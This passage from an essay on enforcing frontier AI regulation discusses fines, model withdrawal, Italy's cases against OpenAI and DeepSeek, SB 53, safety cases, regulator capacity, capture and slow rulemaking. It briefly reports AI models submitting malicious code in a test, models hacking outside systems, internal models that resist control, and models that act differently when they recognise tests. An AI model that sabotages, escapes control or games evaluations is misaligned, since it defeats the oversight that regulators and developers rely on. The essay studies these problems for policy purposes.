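Because the ceiling depends on turnover, a regulator can sometimes impose a larger fine by waiting. If the "preceding year" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, the ceiling for a fine in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026 and would be several times higher than for an earlier fine. But by then the company may also be earning more from the breach.

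The calculation also leaves out penalties other than the fine. Frontier developers have reputations to protect, unlike Baldwin and Black's itinerant operators. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and a formal investigation might put investors off. Some managers will also comply because they think they should, as many did in Braithwaite's interviews. These factors could matter more than a $168 million fine, but they are hard to measure, and the regulator doesn't control them.

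Having to withdraw a model would hurt a developer far more than a fine would. But under the text of the EU AI Act, the Commission "requests" a withdrawal, and Article 101 punishes refusal with a fine under the same 3 percent ceiling as other violations. A developer willing to pay that fine might therefore hold out for some time.

Businesses and public bodies that rely on a few developers would also lose a tool they use every day if a frontier model were withdrawn, and a government might fear falling behind countries that kept it. Developers know this, so they may doubt that a regulator would go through with a withdrawal. Ayres and Braithwaite's television station was protected in the same way. This argument is an inference, because the Commission has not yet tried to withdraw a frontier model, but it is a good reason to doubt the threat.

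A threat to restrict a single model would be easier to believe than a threat to shut down a company. The Commission could leave customers with the previous version, which would be much less disruptive. Refusing permission for a model that nobody uses yet is also easier than withdrawing one that thousands of businesses depend on. This is a further argument for licensing, apart from the risk of catastrophe.

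Companies can also weaken sanctions before anyone uses them. In *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, Clarke (2019) treats the pyramid as a model from the second half of the twentieth century. He argues that many newer forms of regulation reflect companies' power to resist and subvert control. Industry codes, for example, often hide the absence of safeguards and so hold off real regulation.

For AI in general, Clarke proposes co-regulation. Parliament sets the requirements and sanctions, and then companies, regulators and the people affected negotiate a detailed code. The state can impose a code if they fail to agree. Clarke admits that successful examples are hard to find, and his proposal still needs a credible threat, because companies have little reason to compromise if they think the state will never impose its own code. He also described the organisations working on AI as often small, unstable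 and short-lived. Frontier developers are now few and some are very large. They therefore have a longer future to protect, which helps tit-for-tat work, but they also have more power to resist.

### Developers in other countries

Italy has sanctioned two foreign developers, with different results. In one case, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI made enough of them, including clearer privacy information and a way to opt out of training, for ChatGPT to return about four weeks after the order. The authority had started near the top of the enforcement pyramid and worked down. In December 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company contested.

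By contrast, when the same authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in January 2025 what personal data it collected, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so people in Italy could still run a copy or use another company's version.

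Regulators did have some influence over DeepSeek. Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case after the company promised clearer warnings. This modest demand was more successful than an order to stop, though it also required much less of DeepSeek.

These cases concerned privacy and consumer protection, not catastrophic risk, and they are too few to establish a pattern. They are consistent with a foreign company complying when the market is worth more to it than the cost of compliance. OpenAI's dispute with Italy could also have spread to other countries, because European data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023.

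The EU now uses access to its whole market as leverage. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a developer can't seek out the most lenient member state. But the most the EU can take from a foreign company is its business and assets in the EU. If complying would cost more than these are worth, the company can leave, or train its models elsewhere and delay their release in Europe.

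A developer's departure from the European market might not remove the danger. A developer with no European customers could still test an agent in California that breaks into computers in Europe. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the summer's breaches hit any organisations based in the EU, Stanciuc reports. Keeping a product out of the market works when the product causes the harm, as with the misuse of customers' data, but it does much less about a model that escapes during testing abroad.

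Under networked escalation, Braithwaite's method for weak regulators, a regulator that can't punish a developer may be able to put pressure on the companies that distribute its app, host its weights or rent it computers. But some of those companies have a stake in the outcome. Google runs an app store and rents out computing power, but it also builds frontier models and has invested in Anthropic. It might help a regulator against a foreign rival more readily than against a company it partly owns.

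Campaign groups are more independent. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act. These groups can embarrass the Commission if it backs down, but they can't withdraw a model themselves.

*Taking responsive regulation transnational* (Abbott and Snidal, 2013) extended the theory to international organisations, which usually have little power to punish companies. These organisations can work with companies on voluntary standards, or enlist intermediaries, such as campaign groups and private standard-setters, to influence companies on their behalf, which Abbott and Snidal call orchestration. Their theory concerns transnational business in general. For frontier AI, it offers a way to build the lower layers of a pyramid across borders, but states would still have to provide the severe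 sanctions at the top. Uuk reported that in November 2026 Brussels was hoping for a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. Without one, the United States has far more direct power than the EU over OpenAI and Anthropic, as China does over DeepSeek.

Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, writes about AI governance in general and treats the pyramid more loosely, as a changing toolbox that runs from soft, collaborative measures to hard, adversarial ones. She also wants governments to pay attention to skills, competition and infrastructure. The toolbox is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulators must choose between voluntary codes and bans. More competition might also make withdrawing a model less disruptive, because customers could switch to another developer. But a regulator with plenty of mild tools still needs a sanction that companies fear, and flexibility in choosing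 tools doesn't provide one.

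## Whether regulators can see what developers do and keep pace

Even a sanction that developers fear is useless if the regulator doesn't know when to apply it. The regulator has to find out what a developer is doing, employ people who understand it, and react before the situation changes. Most of the evidence on these points comes from work on AI regulation in general, so applying it to the enforcement pyramid is an inference.

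### What only the developer knows

A developer learns about a model long before anyone outside does. It runs the first safety tests and often uses the model internally before releasing it, if it releases it at all. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic was using one model heavily for coding and other work and had no plans to release it. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their claims. But Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

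A regulator that watches only released products would miss these models. It would also have missed the breaches of summer 2026, which became public because OpenAI and Anthropic announced them (Fortune, 2026). That is to their credit, but another developer might not disclose a breach, just as English fishermen often did not disclose their catches.

A small extension of Scholz's game gives a rough idea of what share of breaches a regulator has to detect. Scholz assumes that the regulator sees every breach. Suppose it instead catches each breach with probability q and trusts any firm it hasn't just caught. A firm can then evade until it is caught, comply for one round to regain trust, and start evading again. That plan is worth (T + wqS)/((1 − w)(1 + wq)), while complying is worth R/(1 − w). Complying does at least as well if w × q is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds with the usual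 payoffs. A firm with a w of 0.8 therefore complies only if the regulator catches at least 83 percent of its breaches. If the regulator's harsh response lowers the firm's payoff by one more unit, the figure falls to 63 percent, so tougher penalties can partly make up for poor detection.

### When test results mislead

Regulators may need more than a developer's test results, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) examined a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested. A regulator that sees only the scores can't tell whether the newer models are safer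 or just better at recognising tests.

The nearest precedent for an AI model that behaves differently during tests is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers designed that software, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. This complicates matters for a regulator that responds to a firm's attitude, because a developer might submit misleading results in good faith.

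Expert outsiders with good access can struggle too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

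A government regulator could read confidential evidence without publishing it. Tripartism would be harder to arrange because developers will resist giving trade secrets to a public interest group that they think might leak them.

### Making developers put it in writing

California's SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation, though the law does not use the term. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

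Unlike the state in Ayres and Braithwaite's version, California does not have to approve these frameworks, so a developer can reduce its chance of breaking its own rules by promising less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but its future is uncertain. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order cannot itself repeal them.

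SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone doesn't qualify under that part of the definition. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. A regulator that relies on these reports could miss some of the early warnings it most needs.

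Whistleblowers can fill some of the gap, though they can reveal only what someone inside the company has noticed. The number of people who spoke to Mills suggests that many employees know about problems and will talk about them, at least anonymously. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem by chance has to rely on more general employment law.

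A safety case requires more of the developer, who must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it will behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A model that performs worse when it recognises a test undermines the first argument. If Mills's sources are right that internal models are hard to contain, the second is weakened too.

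A safety case has the advantage of making the developer show that the model is safe, instead of making the regulator show that it is dangerous. But that works only if the developer needs permission to proceed, and neither California nor the EU requires that permission. A safety case can also be worthless, so someone outside the company has to be able to challenge its argument. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the plane was safe. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on AI companies, similarly warns that compliance can become paperwork that changes little in practice.

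### Regulators' staff and money

Few governments employ many people who could do that. The figures below are from 2024 and 2025, and the bodies may have grown since.

| Body | Resources | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff (2025) | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025) | Tests models by agreement |
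| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Tests models by agreement |

Anthropic spent about $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, judging by its revenue and operating loss. At that rate, it spends the British institute's annual budget in about half a day. The comparison overstates the regulator's disadvantage, because much of Anthropic's money goes on computing power, which a regulator needs much less of. Pay is a harder problem, since people who could find flaws in a safety case can usually earn far more at a developer.

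Guihot, Matthew and Suzor (2017), in *Nudging Robots*, anticipated this problem for AI in general. They argued that governments had lost resources while technology companies gained power, which left the industry to write its own codes. They proposed that governments start by signalling what they expect, to "nudge" developers. Regulators would then get involved with the industry, learn how it works and regulate the riskiest uses first. This approach requires few resources and would give regulators some of the knowledge they lack. But a developer racing its rivals can ignore a nudge, and close involvement with a few companies risks regulatory capture.

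Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that AI companies pay for regulatory expertise. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one, and the private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. They could pay market salaries, while the government would only have to check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fail. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a market would regulate.

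Developers may hire the most lenient private regulator. The government is supposed to prevent this by checking outcomes, which is feasible for products such as self-driving cars because crashes are frequent enough to count. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so a lax private regulator could have a perfect record until a model did enormous damage. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which requires the same expertise it was relying on private regulators to provide.

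*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends private bodies over a central regulator, partly because the industry might capture the regulator. But private bodies that depend on developers for their income are at least as easy to capture.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes outside auditing, one element of a regulatory market. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to audit against. Because the commitments are voluntary, a developer could also drop an auditor it found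 too strict.

Regulatory capture is a greater risk in the AI industry than in most. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, and 15 named agenda-setting as a way the industry exerts influence.

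In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map the full range of capture tactics. They listed 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, funding research and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were shaping public debate and evading existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

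The study is more useful as a catalogue than as a measurement. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the articles from a collection they had assembled on regulation and capture, and the other 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they had no label in common until they discussed it. The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has. They also define capture broadly enough to include ignoring copyright law, which is illegal but doesn't necessarily involve capturing a regulator.

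### Rules that arrive late

Even an expert and independent regulator can be too slow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would become 32 times as long in the 18 months a regulator might take to write a rule. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would become about six times as long.

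A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, and they have clear goals that a computer can check. METR (2026) warns that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

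METR's time horizon trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. What the trend means for work outside the benchmark is less clear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

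A regulator can expect the models it regulates when a rule takes effect to be much more capable than those it studied when drafting the rule. But a horizon that is 32 times as long doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous, because danger also depends on what the model can do outside software, who can use it and how well the safeguards work.

The EU has had trouble keeping to its own timetable. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and a further group to August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026), partly because the detailed technical standards weren't ready. Birhane and colleagues see the Commission's wider push to simplify the Act as a sign of industry influence, but missing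 standards would have been a problem for any regulator.

The postponement did not cover the separate rules for frontier models, so it is evidence only about slow law in general. Law can also move faster. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply about four months after the amendment came into force. Lawmakers could define that conduct in advance, which is much harder for dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen yet.

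Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, suggest a way around the delay. Lawmakers would start with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI be safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers comply, and the regulator would write more detailed rules as it learned which practices work. The proposal directly concerns frontier AI but does not depend on the enforcement pyramid. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules.

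Schuett and colleagues accept that principles cost more to enforce than rules, which is a serious drawback if regulators are short of money and staff. They therefore want governments to build regulatory capacity urgently. Without that capacity, starting with principles could leave developers to decide for themselves what "safe" means.

Principles can also leave a developer unsure what counts as a breach. Suppose tests find a small chance that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and the developer releases the model with safeguards it considers adequate. The regulator might call that a breach of the duty to be safe, while the developer sincerely believes it complied. If the regulator punishes the developer, the developer will think the regulator stopped cooperating first, and cooperation may collapse. Defra's prosecutions of farmers under vague laws went wrong in much the same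 way. Courts may also be reluctant to uphold a huge fine for breaking a principle that reasonable people interpret differently.

British workplace safety law requires employers to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". This standard is vague, but an inspector can issue an improvement notice that identifies a breach and sets a deadline for fixing it. Ignoring the notice is an offence. A regulator could use a similar notice to tell a frontier developer what a vague principle required in its case before moving further up the enforcement pyramid, though this would give little protection if the first breach was a catastrophe.

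*Moving Horizons* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024), a proposal from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, combines responsive regulation with risk-based regulation. It pairs the pyramid of sanctions with Braithwaite's later pyramid of supports, which rewards and builds on what firms do well. It also adopts networked escalation, in which companies regulate themselves at first, then industry and professional bodies step in, then government regulators, and finally the state can shut a system down. The starting point depends on how severe the risk is, which partly answers the objection that persuasion is too slow for dangerous systems. But someone still has to assess the risk correctly at the outset, when the developer knows far more than anyone else.

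Saran and colleagues also take a lesson from Covid vaccines, which went through controlled tests and then larger trials before general sale, even though people were dying. Releasing an AI model in similar stages would give a regulator time to learn about it while few people were using it. Staged release would not help with a model that the developer keeps for its own use.
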